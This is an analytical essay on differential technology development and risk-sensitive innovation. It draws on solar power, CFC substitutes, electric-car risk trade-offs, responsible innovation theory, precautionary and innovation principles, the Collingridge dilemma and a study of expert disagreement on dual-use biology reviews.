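In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues made the best-known forecast based on such curves. They estimated the future cost of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers (devices that use electricity to make hydrogen), and compared a rapid switch to these technologies with continued reliance on fossil fuels. They expect the energy system to cost $5.9 trillion a year in 2050 after a fast transition, against $6.3 trillion without one. The total saving is worth about $12 trillion today if future savings are discounted at 1.4% a year, and about $5 trillion at 5%. They estimate a roughly 80% chance that the fast transition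 is cheaper, without counting any benefit from avoiding climate damage.

Way and colleagues tested their forecasting method against the past prices of more than 50 technologies, which is a good reason to take their estimates seriously. However, the forecasts are conditional on deployment. They estimate how cheap solar power will become if the world installs a given amount, but not whether the world will install that much.

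For the price to keep falling steadily each year, cumulative sales must keep doubling quickly. PV Tech reports that the world added a record 664 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, bringing the total above 3,000 gigawatts. If yearly additions stay at that level, the next doubling will take about four and a half years and the one after it about nine. GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* describes a 2026 industry forecast that yearly installations would fall in 2026 for the first time in over two decades, mainly because of China, and then recover to 864 gigawatts by 2030.

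Solar power's progress in displacing fossil fuels has so far been more modest than its fall in price. IEA PVPS's *Trends 2025* (2025) estimates that the panels in place at the start of 2025 could supply at least 10% of the world's electricity that year and avoid just over a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 2.8% of energy-related emissions. That is about a third of a kilogram avoided per kilowatt-hour, whereas a coal plant emits roughly a kilogram, so the estimate seems to be based on solar power mostly displacing something cleaner than coal. Any such figure depends on a judgement about what would otherwise have generated the electricity.

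Solar power supports the proposal's claim that governments can deliberately speed up a substitute's development, and the 2022 abstract's claim that the approach can work even late in the spread of a harmful technology. It also shows that the process can be slow, since the learning curve covers almost fifty years and fossil fuels kept their lead for most of that time.

### Replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals

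Sandberg also cites the replacements for ozone-depleting substances as good examples of substitutes. The most important of these substances were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Countries agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to phase them out, while chemical companies developed alternatives.

Price alone could hardly have achieved this. One household's refrigerator has a negligible effect on the ozone layer, so a buyer has no private reason to pay more for a safer coolant. Regulation guaranteed a market for the replacements, which in turn made the regulation easier to accept and enforce. Sandberg finds that bans tend to hold when few people want the banned technology, and a good substitute reduces the number who do. The substitute only has to be good enough that countries will agree to the ban and most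 users will obey it. It doesn't have to be cheaper than the original, whereas solar power eventually has to be cheaper than fossil fuels where governments do not restrict them.

CFCs were themselves introduced as a substitute for ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide, toxic gases that could poison a household if the refrigerator leaked. The economist Joshua Gans names freon, a brand of CFC coolant, as an invention whose benefits did not outweigh its harms. Yet when freon was new, it met every condition for a substitute technology, because it cooled food as well as the older gases, was much less likely to poison anyone, and replaced those gases in home kitchens.

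The next replacements had problems too. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons still damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut back on those as well. This was still progress, because each switch reduced the most serious harm known at the time. But calling something a substitute technology is a judgement that later evidence can overturn.

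### When a substitute moves the harm

The main objection to substitutes is that they involve risk-risk trade-offs, in which an effort to reduce one risk creates or increases another. *The low‐carbon risk society* finds all four of its types of side effect (offset, transfer, substitution and transformation) in electric cars. (A "risk substitution" in this scheme is a type of side effect and has nothing to do with substitute technologies as a category.)

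| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of risk** | Offset: owners drive further because they think of the car as clean | Transfer: air pollution moves from exhaust pipes to the surroundings of power plants |
| **Different kind of risk** | Substitution: drivers become anxious about running out of charge | Transformation: demand for cobalt and lithium increases reliance on exploitative mining |

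The offset could be large. The review puts the reduction in carbon dioxide from electric cars at 40% to 60%, and cites a finding that people drove them almost 65% further than older conventional cars. At that rate, each kilometre in an electric car displaces only about 0.61 kilometres in a conventional one. If the electric car emits 40% less per kilometre, *s*/*r* is 0.6, and the extra driving cancels almost all of the benefit. If it emits 60% less, total emissions still fall by about a third.

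The 65% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because people tend to drive new cars more than old ones, whatever the engine. Some of the extra distance may also replace trips that the household used to make in a second car. But the calculation shows why a substitute cannot be judged by its emissions per kilometre alone.

Electric cars also show that displacement can be local. Many of the conventional cars they replace are sold to buyers in South America, sub-Saharan Africa and other places with looser environmental rules. A city that counts only the cars on its own roads will record a complete replacement. The global effect depends on whether the exported car replaces an even dirtier one or lets somebody drive who otherwise would not.

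Besides its case studies, the review collects 75 risk-risk trade-offs from the wider literature: 25 substitutions, 19 offsets, 17 transformations and 14 transfers. Benjamin Sovacool, who wrote it, chose the examples to show a range of types, so these numbers do not indicate how common each type is. He also deliberately left out the side benefits of low-carbon technologies and the harm from continuing without them. The twelve trade-offs he lists for solar panels therefore do not justify keeping coal, which also has many trade-offs.

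### What a portfolio view would have to count

Defenders of the 2022 proposal can reply that its portfolio view is meant to catch such effects. Anyone judging the whole technology portfolio has to include the power plant and the mine, which someone judging only the electric car may overlook. The abstract of the 2023 revision leaves part of this work to a later stage, when options are considered more broadly. Under either version, someone has to count these effects, which is demanding.

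Environmental law offers a partial precedent. Winter's *Substitution* describes how regulators traditionally examined only the option an operator had chosen, whereas some laws now require them to compare it with alternatives. Regulators may then reject a planned activity because a less harmful one is available. A funder who follows the 2022 proposal has a harder task, because some of the alternatives do not exist yet.

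The harms of a substitute should be counted net of the harms it displaces. Mining copper and other metals for solar panels harms people, but so does mining coal, so the relevant figure is the harm from the additional metal mining minus the harm from the coal mining it displaces. In the notation used above, this means calculating *s* − *dr* separately for each kind of harm and each affected group, then adding the results. Counting only the harms of the new technology would make almost any substitute look bad.

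The analyst also needs weights to add up the results, because a tonne of carbon dioxide and a miner's injured lungs have no common unit. *The low‐carbon risk society* recommends six criteria from the risk researchers John Graham and Jonathan Wiener: the probability of each risk, the number of people exposed, the certainty of the estimate, the severity of the outcome, its distribution and its timing. The number of people exposed can change the verdict by itself. A lifetime cancer risk of one in a million means 0.001 expected cases among 1,000 homeowners, but 200 among 200 million people. The advice on certainty is to treat both risks alike, so an analyst who uses the worst case for the old risk should also use the worst case for the new one.

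The criteria on distribution and severity require moral judgements, and people who agree on the size of every harm may still weigh the harms differently. The weighting hardly matters when a substitute does better on nearly every kind of harm, as solar power probably does against coal, but it matters a great deal when the gains and losses fall on different people. The review warns of "omitted voices", meaning people who bear a risk but have no part in the decision. Cobalt miners, for example, are rarely consulted about transport policy in Europe.

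Even a careful count of harms includes only those that somebody has thought of. An assessment of freon in 1930 would have compared the dangers of poisoning and fire but omitted damage to the ozone layer, which scientists did not connect with CFCs until the 1970s. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues that information about a technology is scarcest while it is emerging, and recommends that regulators periodically review their decisions and update them as evidence comes in. For a substitute technology, this would mean continuing to measure its harms after it dominates the market, when its supporters have the least reason to look for them.

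## What the proposal takes from responsible innovation

Sandbrink and his co-authors first placed their proposal in the tradition of responsible innovation. A central concern of that tradition is deciding whose harms count and revising that decision as evidence comes in. By 2022, its scholars had worked on such questions for more than a decade, and they rely much more on public deliberation than the proposal does.

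Responsible innovation has no agreed definition. *Responsible innovation scholarship* (Fisher, Smolka and colleagues, 2024) reviewed just over 300 articles from the first ten years of the Journal of Responsible Innovation and found the concept "underdetermined, contested". Its sample of related ideas from the journal has more than sixty entries, from citizen science to privacy by design. Two accounts from 2013 are definite enough to compare with the proposal.

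### The four dimensions

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework with four dimensions. Anticipation means asking "what if" questions about a technology, including about its unintended effects. Inclusion means opening up the purposes of research to people outside the laboratory and the funding agency. Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and accept that others may see the problem differently. Responsiveness is the ability to change course based on what is learned through the other three. Cuppen, van de Grift and Pesch use the framework's accounts of anticipation and reflexivity in *Reviewing responsible research and innovation* to ask what the field can offer research on sustainable innovation.

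The three authors tried out their framework on SPICE, a British geoengineering project. Its researchers wanted to pump water up a hose attached to a balloon to test equipment that might one day spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The funder made the test conditional on a review by a panel, which asked, among other things, whether the team had considered future uses of the work and found ways to understand public views. The funder postponed the test, and the team cancelled it in 2012.

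The other account comes from René von Schomberg's *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013). Von Schomberg, then an official in the European Commission's research directorate, describes responsible innovation as a strategy by which stakeholders respond to one another and share responsibility for outcomes related to "grand challenges" such as climate change and pandemics.

Von Schomberg starts from an imbalance in how modern states treat new products. Before a company can sell certain products, it has to satisfy regulators about their efficacy, quality and safety. The state therefore has a formal procedure for judging risks, but it has none for judging benefits, which it leaves to the market. Governments justify research spending by its expected effect on the economy as a whole. Von Schomberg cites an estimate that the European Union could create 3.7 million jobs by spending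 3% of its GDP on research and development, a figure that does not depend on which technologies the money produces.

He proposes judging benefits by goals that Europeans have already agreed on democratically. Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union commits the Union to sustainable development, social justice, a competitive market economy and a high level of environmental protection, among other things. He calls these goals "normative anchor points". Their advantage is that people can decide what research should be for without first settling what a good life is.

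The 2022 proposal fills part of the gap that von Schomberg describes. When one technology reduces the risk from another, the reduction is a public benefit that buyers rarely pay for in full, and analysts can sometimes estimate it before the product reaches the market. But the proposal gives no way to judge any other benefit. The anchor points don't fully solve that problem either, since they can conflict. Closing coal plants protects the environment but may raise unemployment in mining towns, and the treaty includes goals for both the environment and employment without ranking them.

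### Preparing for several futures

Anticipation has its own branch of research. In 2008 Daniel Barben, Erik Fisher, Cynthia Selin and David Guston described the anticipatory governance of nanotechnology as a combination of foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means working out several plausible futures for a technology, engagement means discussing them with the public while the technology can still change, and integration means bringing social scientists and ethicists into laboratories to work with researchers. *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation* (Matsuo, Hagino and colleagues, 2026) defines anticipatory governance more loosely, as understanding a technology's possible effects on society in advance and preparing for them.

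Matsuo and colleagues give an example from a Japanese programme to develop biological manufacturing with lower carbon emissions. Its researchers held small "horizon scanning" discussions to look for early signs of technical and social change, and realised they had to design their research around the raw materials available in Japan. This modest result changed how the scientists thought about their work while they were still planning it. Matsuo and colleagues also report that such efforts in Japan remain sporadic, and that researchers have no shared idea of what these efforts should involve.

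Anticipatory governance prepares for several futures partly because people have not yet chosen among them. Valdivia and Guston (2016), in *Responsible Innovation*, argue that innovation and society can develop along several paths at any given time, and that people can to some extent choose the path collectively. Relying on a single forecast treats that choice as already made. Users also change what a technology is for. Von Schomberg's example is Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for video games that surgeons adapted for keyhole surgery, a use Microsoft had not foreseen.

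There is also a practical reason to consider several futures. Suppose a new technology will cause one of three equally serious kinds of harm, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. One remedy prevents 80% of the first kind and none of the others, while another prevents 50% of every kind. The specialized remedy works better in the most likely future, but it reduces expected harm by only 40%, compared with 50% for the general one. It would be the better choice only if the first kind of harm had a probability above 62.5%. Sandbrink's preference for measures that work against natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics follows the same reasoning.

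Differential technology development needs more definite anticipation than this. Its users have to know which technologies reduce the risks from which others, and whether their intervention would change the time between their arrivals, though they don't have to predict the year any of them will arrive. The proposal therefore inherits the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown.

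### From one technology to a portfolio

The proposal's main addition to responsible innovation is to judge technologies in relation to one another. SPICE illustrates the 2022 abstract's criticism that responsible innovation has concentrated on shaping individual technologies. The panel's criteria covered the balloon test and its possible uses, but not whether another climate technology, such as cheap carbon removal, should come first.

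The complaint is less fair to von Schomberg, who wanted to steer whole research programmes towards public goals. His later *Why Responsible Innovation* (2019) describes six deficits in the global research and innovation system, so he was concerned with more than any single technology. Fisher and colleagues' sample also includes "mission-oriented innovation", which is policy that directs many projects towards one social goal.

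A mission still differs from a portfolio in the proposal's sense. A research programme on pandemics could fund both adaptable vaccines and experiments that make viruses more transmissible to study them. Both could count as contributions to the goal. Under the proposal, the programme's managers would ask how each project changes the danger from the other, and whether the vaccines should exist before the experiments begin. Sandberg describes this as an additional framework, which treats the portfolio as a system whose internal interactions people can exploit. "Additional" seems right, because the managers would still have to ask whether each project is safe and ethical in itself.

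Counting interactions also answers part of an older criticism. In *Towards innovation democracy*, Stirling (2014) objects to scrutiny that considers only particular, direct risks. The proposal considers indirect effects too, since it values a vaccine for reducing the danger from something else. But the two later versions concentrate on specific risks, which brings back some of the narrowness Stirling objects to.

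The proposal also broadens responsiveness. In the four-dimension framework, innovators respond by changing the shape or direction of their work. Under the proposal, they can also change its timing relative to other work. For example, a funder with doubts about a project could postpone it until a particular safeguard exists, instead of approving or cancelling it.

The proposal has much less to offer on reflexivity. Von Schomberg shows why this matters with the story of Bartolomeu de Gusmão, a Portuguese priest who told his king in the early 18th century that he had invented a flying machine. Gusmão warned that criminals would use it to escape abroad, so its use would have to be limited. The king gave him the exclusive right to perfect it and threatened death for anyone who copied it. For von Schomberg, this is an older idea of responsibility, in which a dangerous invention is safe as long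 as the right people control it. He sees traces of it in the politics of nuclear non-proliferation.

Bostrom's exception for countries "we identify as responsible" belongs to the same tradition, because it makes a technology's value depend on who owns it. The abstracts of the 2022 proposal contain no such exception. They sort technologies by their effects, which is closer to the modern approach that von Schomberg describes. But whoever does the sorting may have an interest in the result. A company that sells a new pesticide has good reason to call its competitor's product risk-increasing and its own a substitute. Reflexivity would require the company, or whoever relies on its advice, to examine that interest openly. None of the abstracts includes this step, although Nielsen's suggestion of independent and repeated assessments would partly supply it.

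### The public's say

Inclusion is the largest omission. All three abstracts address governments, funders and companies but give no role to the public or to the people who would bear the risks. The 2023 abstract comes closest, because it refers the options for "more holistic consideration" and keeps broader responsible innovation governance in place. The public could deliberate at that stage, but by then experts would already have decided which risk to reduce and which technologies to compare.

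Sandberg offers a reason to think that the omission matters less than it seems. He writes that people often disagree about a technology's value and consequences, but often disagree less about what makes it safer. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power, for example, can both want better reactor containment. He also argues that a technological fix works best where people can assess its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Human enhancement technologies usually don't meet this condition, because people disagree about whether the enhancement would be good at all.

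If funders kept to cases that meet Sandberg's condition, they could manage with little public deliberation. But somebody would still have to decide that the criteria are uncontroversial, and the missile shield shows that one side can see a device as obviously protective while the other sees it as a threat. The condition also covers only the protective technology. Delaying another technology affects people who hoped to use it, such as patients waiting for a treatment, and they may strongly disagree that the delay is worth it.

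Another of Sandberg's arguments conflicts with inclusion more directly. He discusses the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, a harmful step becomes likely because somebody will misjudge it. He thinks the same effect is helpful for protective technologies, since a good project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of supporting a project, the chance that at least one will is about 89%.

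The same arithmetic applies to a bad project that looks protective, so the blessing depends on the funders' judgement being generally right. Even when they are right, one foundation may have changed the order in which technologies reach everyone else. Valdivia and Guston want the choice among possible paths to be more consistent with democratic principles, and a private foundation's decision is not democratic even if it turns out well. This does not rule out paying for a vaccine, which few people would oppose, but it is a stronger objection when a funder wants to speed up surveillance or slow down a popular technology.

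Asking the public to vote on individual projects would probably make matters worse. Von Schomberg describes YouCut, a website where the American politician Eric Cantor invited citizens to vote for cuts to federal programmes. Cantor had complained about public money for research on video games. Von Schomberg wonders whether people would have objected to such research if they had known that gaming technology could help surgeons. Voters who see one project at a time will miss the interactions that the proposal is meant to identify. It would be more sensible to ask the public which risks matter most and who may fairly bear them, and to leave mapping the interactions to analysts whose work others can check.

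Matsuo and colleagues describe a trade-off that any such arrangement would face. Governments can enforce their decisions but move slowly, and their expert councils often leave out the citizens a technology would affect. Research communities can act quickly once their members agree, but their rules lack enforcement and legitimacy. A philanthropic funder applying the proposal alone would resemble the research communities in this respect, with the important difference that it has money.

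### How the three versions differ

The proposal's relation to responsible innovation changed as Sandbrink and colleagues revised it. They had chosen the preprint's name to fit that literature, but replaced the name in 2024. The table compares the titles and abstracts of the three versions.

| | Preprint, October 2022 | Revision, December 2023 | Journal article, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Differential technology development | Differential technology development | Risk-sensitive innovation |
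| Description in the title | "A responsible innovation principle" | "An innovation governance consideration" | "Leveraging interactions between technologies" |
| Responsible innovation in the abstract | Too focused on individual technologies | Broader governance, which the approach does not replace | No mention |
| Target | Risks from other technologies, including "potential catastrophic risks" | "A specific risk" | "Specific risks" |
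| Action against risk-increasing technologies | Delay | Delay or halt | Delay or halt |
| Use late in a harmful technology's spread | Still possible | No mention | No mention |

The abstract of the 2022 preprint of *Differential technology development* proposes a principle that "calls for" people to use the interactions between technologies. The 2023 revision's abstract drops the word "principle" and describes an approach that "involves considering opportunities" to do so. In the 2024 abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues keep the word "approach" but drop the "lens" and the statement about broader governance. Responsible innovation remains there only as a keyword, listed beside "differential technological development".

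The authors do not explain these changes in the abstracts, and the changes do not all go in one direction. The 2023 revision is more modest about the proposal's status, yet it adds the option of halting a technology. The 2024 abstract is in some ways the most confident, since it says that the approach "can also address" risks from synthetic biology and AI, while the earlier ones say that it "may be particularly promising" for them.

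Dropping the word "catastrophic" has a clearer practical effect, because it leaves readers no particular reason to start with the rarest and worst outcomes. A transport ministry, for example, could apply risk-sensitive innovation to urban air pollution and be using it exactly as described.

The word "specific" also makes the proposal easier to put into practice, because an analyst can trace how five technologies affect one named risk much more easily than how they affect society in general. But someone has to choose that risk. Responsible innovation treats choosing the problem as part of what the public should discuss, while the later abstracts start with the problem already chosen.

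### Principles and lenses

A principle commits people to more than a lens does. Suppose a research agency can fund either better screening of DNA orders, which would make it harder to obtain the genes of a dangerous virus, or a faster method of making DNA. If the agency has adopted a principle of advancing risk-reducing technologies first, it needs a good reason to choose the faster method. With a lens, it only has to consider the screening project, and can then choose the faster method for any reason that would have been acceptable before.

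Two better-known principles show how strong a principle can be. Under a precautionary principle, governments need not wait for proof of harm before acting against a danger, while under an innovation principle they should consider what society loses when they hold an innovation back. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) examines both as guides to governing AI and identifies three degrees of strength among the more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle.

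The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, does not mention costs and puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. The super-strong version stops the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, this requires complete certainty, which no court requires even for a criminal conviction.

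Innovation principles vary in the same way. Since 2013, an industry group in Brussels has asked European institutions to fully assess how their proposals would affect innovation. Kaivanto cautiously reads this as a demand for complete accounting. At the other extreme, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

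Kaivanto concludes that the weak versions are compatible because both require governments to consider both the mistake of stopping a harmless innovation and that of allowing a harmful one. He uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on unreliable evidence, to work out when a regulator should act at once or wait.

In a simplified version, each technology gets a score based on the evidence about it. Scores average 0 for harmless technologies and *d* for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator stops every technology that scores above some cutoff. Let *R* be the probability that a technology is harmless times the loss from stopping a harmless one, divided by the probability that it is harmful times the loss from allowing a harmful one. The cutoff with the lowest expected loss is then (ln *R*)/*d* + *d*/2. The next table gives the results when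 *d* is 1.

| *R* | Harmless technologies stopped | Harmful technologies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 88% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 10 | Under 1% | 4% |

When *R* is 0.1, the regulator will stop the technology on almost any evidence, so it gains little by waiting and should intervene now. When *R* is 10, almost no evidence would justify stopping the technology, so the regulator should let it go ahead. Between these values, the evidence could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. If the evidence cannot distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones, this middle range disappears, and the decision depends only on whether *R* is above or below 1. He suggests that a public that has lost trust in science is effectively in this position. Groups that see the costs differently will then demand opposite policies, and new studies will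 not change their demands.

The principles of precaution and innovation both largely take the harm from a mistake as given. Differential technology development adds a way to change it, by developing protective technologies. If a vaccine cuts the harm from wrongly allowing a line of research by 80%, *R* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and research that regulators would have stopped on almost any evidence now has a fair chance of approval. Advocates of precaution and of innovation could both support paying for the vaccine. However, a larger amount of risky research would then go ahead, so the funder would also have to allow for risk compensation.

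The calculation works only if people are willing to trade harms and losses against each other. Kaivanto argues that the strong versions of both principles rest on "protected values", which their holders refuse to trade for anything else. The proposal has the same limit. Someone who regards a technology as wrong in itself, for instance because it alters human embryos, will reject it even if it lowers the total risk across a portfolio.

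Counting only one risk can also make *R* look too large and approval look safer than it is. Kaivanto sees a related problem with AI foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers use to build many products. Regulators can often learn about the costs of a narrower AI product in a "sandbox", a supervised trial of limited size and length, but he thinks foundation models have too many possible uses for anyone to identify their costs credibly.

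The principle that Sandbrink and colleagues proposed in 2022 was already weaker than any of these. In their abstract, they set no burden of proof or threshold of danger, and say only that delaying risk-increasing technologies "may be beneficial". The change from a principle to a lens in 2023 therefore altered the label more than the obligation. The label still matters, because officials can cite a principle to justify a decision made on other grounds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, observes that governments have invoked the precautionary principle for several decisions on energy technology that arguably owed more to politics and existing perceptions of risk than to evaluation or deliberation. A lens provides less justification of this kind, but it is also much easier to ignore, because an agency can consider the options every year and never choose one.

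### Criticism of responsible innovation

Some critics think responsible innovation asks for too much. *The Luddites' Veto*, an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, considers the precautionary principle misguided but at least aimed at preventing harm to health and the environment. It objects that responsible innovation goes further, and quotes three leading scholars in the field, Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, who described it in 2021 as "a move from risk governance to innovation governance".

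The proposal is concerned with whether technologies make society safer, not with their wider purposes, so it remains a form of risk governance. "Risk-sensitive innovation" therefore describes it better than "responsible innovation principle" did. This narrower focus should also make it easier for readers of Reason to accept. The article quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned in 1988 that making new things harder to try can leave existing hazards in place. Differential technology development addresses that warning by speeding up the technologies that reduce hazards, and Sandberg emphasizes that it preserves the freedom to innovate. Wildavsky's argument still counts against the other half of the proposal, which is to delay some technologies, because a delayed technology might have reduced a hazard that nobody was thinking about.

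Other critics, from inside the field, think it has asked for too little or for the wrong things. One concern is "societal alignment", the problem of matching research to the needs of publics who want different things. Better forecasting cannot solve this. Smart electricity grids, for example, vary the price through the day so that people use more power when it is plentiful. This makes solar and wind power more useful, so a portfolio analysis of climate risk would probably favour smart grids. But households that cannot change their routines or afford new equipment may pay more. Even if engineers predicted all of this correctly, people would still disagree about whether it is fair. A funder using the proposal would therefore need to look at who gains and loses, even after establishing that a technology reduces the chosen risk.

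Possati (2024), in *Exploring the Geopolitical Limits of Responsible Innovation and Technology Assessment*, argues that responsible innovation depends on the liberal world order, which he considers to be in crisis. He also thinks it struggles with technical systems that cross borders and influence what states decide. If he is right, its methods will work badly where governments are rivals or do not allow open debate. This would make it harder to delay technologies than to accelerate them. A country can develop vaccines or clean energy without its rivals' agreement, but delaying a technology usually requires their cooperation, or at least a lead over them. In a hostile world, the proposal would therefore rely more on acceleration. It would also be unclear whose portfolio of technologies counts, since no government funds or regulates all the world's technologies.

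Writing about Palestine in *What's left of responsible innovation after Gaza*, Pansera (2025) argues that the concepts of responsible innovation often fail where technological development is inseparable from violence against a population, and that the field's scholars risk complicity if they ignore this. He rejects the idea that technology is neutral. Readers who dispute his account of the conflict can still apply his point about concepts to the proposal's categories, which define a risk-increasing technology by its harm to "society". During a war or an occupation, the people on both sides do not form a single society whose risks an analyst could add up without controversy. For example, an analyst may classify a missile interceptor differently depending on whether they count the people on both sides.

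## Foreseeing risks and changing the order of technologies

Suppose that people have agreed which risk to reduce and whose harms to count. The case for using differential technology development against that risk then rests on four premises:

1. Technologies raise or lower one another's risks.
2. People can foresee some of these effects.
3. People can change when technologies arrive relative to one another.
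4. The benefit of doing so exceeds the cost.

Familiar cases such as vaccines and low-emission energy show that technologies affect one another's risks. It is harder to show that people can foresee those risks and control when technologies are developed. In the abstracts of all three versions of the proposal, Sandbrink and colleagues judge both "sometimes viable", but they don't say how often or how anyone could tell beforehand. They also don't weigh the benefits against the drawbacks in any of the abstracts.

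### What a shorter gap is worth

A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose a hazardous technology carries a 2% chance of disaster each year until a remedy arrives, and the remedy removes the risk completely. If the remedy arrives ten years after the hazard, the chance of at least one disaster in the meantime is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If it arrives five years after, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Halving the gap therefore nearly halves the risk, even though the hazardous technology still arrives and the remedy is no better.

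The chance of disaster falls by 8.7 percentage points whether a funder brings the remedy forward by five years or a government delays the hazard by five years. Delay, however, also deprives people of the hazardous technology's benefits. If they lose five years of benefits, the delay is worthwhile only if a disaster would do more harm than about 58 years of those benefits could offset (5 divided by 0.087). An experiment that could start a pandemic might easily meet this condition, while a useful industrial chemical might not. Speeding up the remedy forgoes none of these benefits, and its main cost is the research money.

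The example assumes that the funder has picked a real remedy. Suppose the funder is right only 60% of the time, and each mistake widens the gap from ten years to fifteen, perhaps because the project speeds up the hazard. A mistake then raises the chance of disaster to 26.1%. On average the funder reduces the risk by only about 2 percentage points, and a funder who was right slightly less than half the time would increase it.

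### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known reason to doubt that people can foresee a technology's risks and control the timing of its development comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science. He argued that early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well, and that by the time the harms are clear, too many people depend on it for anyone to change it easily. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review his work in light of current concerns about accountability and public engagement.

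Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why a technology tends to be easiest to control before its effects are known. A young technology's design is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once people use it widely and adjust their lives to it. That adjustment also gives companies and customers an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Parson also describes a version of the problem that does not depend on a technology's age. When nobody knows how many fish a fishery can safely yield, political pressure favours optimistic estimates, so people overfish despite laws against it.

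Parson thinks experience since the 1970s refutes the dilemma if it is taken literally to mean that no technology's risks can be controlled. Industrial democracies have managed new technologies well when they cause harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists can work out what a factory's chimney will emit when its process is new. Regulators often acted late even in these cases. They required cleaner cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, and this worked only because the damage was slow and partly reversible.

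Nuclear power was Collingridge's clearest example of the dilemma, yet Parson counts it as a success for risk management. Its failures are hard to predict, but it operates in a small number of facilities run by competent organisations, which can build in several layers of protection. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Chernobyl caused about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 deaths from cancer, well below the estimated 13,200 deaths that pollution from American coal plants caused in 2010 alone.

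A technology's harms have been harder to control when they arise through a newly discovered mechanism, when they depend on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is a diffuse capability with many uses. Freon, for example, damaged the ozone layer through a newly discovered mechanism.

Differential technology development makes the dilemma somewhat easier to escape, because people can use what they learn about one technology to shape another. Once a hazardous technology is in wide use, people know much more about its harms but may be unable to change it. A defence against it may still be new and easy to shape, and does not require the agreement of the hazardous technology's owners. This advantage is smaller for a safety technology, because the owners still have to adopt it. Both kinds of protective technology are new, so their harms may be as poorly understood as those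 of freon were in 1930.

### Which dangers people can foresee

Sandberg suggests three conditions under which people can usually foresee a technology's effects well enough to act. One is that the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that people could predict the destructiveness of nuclear weapons long before anyone built them. Experiments that make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible are another example, because the transmissibility they aim for is what makes them dangerous.

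Another condition is that the technology improves in small steps, so that people can extrapolate from earlier versions. Because the cost of reading DNA has fallen exponentially, Sandberg expected that keeping one's genome private would become nearly impossible. He also extrapolated from the growing abilities of existing language models to predict new kinds of scams and disinformation.

Slow or uneven adoption also helps, because people can observe the harm while there is still time to respond. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to learn how crashes injured people and to develop protection. This approach relies more on experience than foresight, and society must survive the early accidents. It therefore suits frequent, limited harms but offers little help against a single disaster from which nobody recovers.

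Sandberg also gives an example of a failure to foresee a military use. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. Hiding from radar seems to have an obvious military use, and noticing such uses was the censors' job. If they could miss it during the Cold War, a research funder with less expertise could easily miss something similar.

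Inventors are not reliable judges either. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. Sandberg concludes that such judgements are often unreliable but sometimes sound. He finds it fairly obvious that solar power is roughly good and that a new, long-lived environmental poison is roughly bad. Funders need the least help with clear cases like these, so a practical test of foresight has to include technologies whose danger is debatable.

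### How far reviewers disagree

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) ran such a test in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They recruited 18 experts experienced in reviewing dual-use research and 49 students of synthetic biology, a field that engineers living things. In 2021, participants assessed up to four real projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams build biological systems. One project involved insects as vectors, and another involved producing psilocybin, a psychedelic drug.

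Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. They read a briefing of four to eight pages and answered questions adapted from the United States government's guidance. They then rated the overall risk of misuse from 1 to 5 and decided whether the team should adopt each of eight precautions, which ranged from more training to stopping the project.

On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five possible values. Their ratings of individual projects varied as much as the students' did, so experience had apparently not led them to a common standard. They disagreed even more about the field as a whole, with estimates ranging from 3% to 100% for the share of current synthetic biology research that could count as "dual use research of concern", the government's term for work that others could readily misuse to do serious harm.

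Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60% of the precautions. Picking at random would have produced about 58% agreement, given that experts recommended about 2.4 of the eight precautions on average. Agreement on whether to modify or stop a project was higher, at 81%, mainly because experts seldom wanted to do either.

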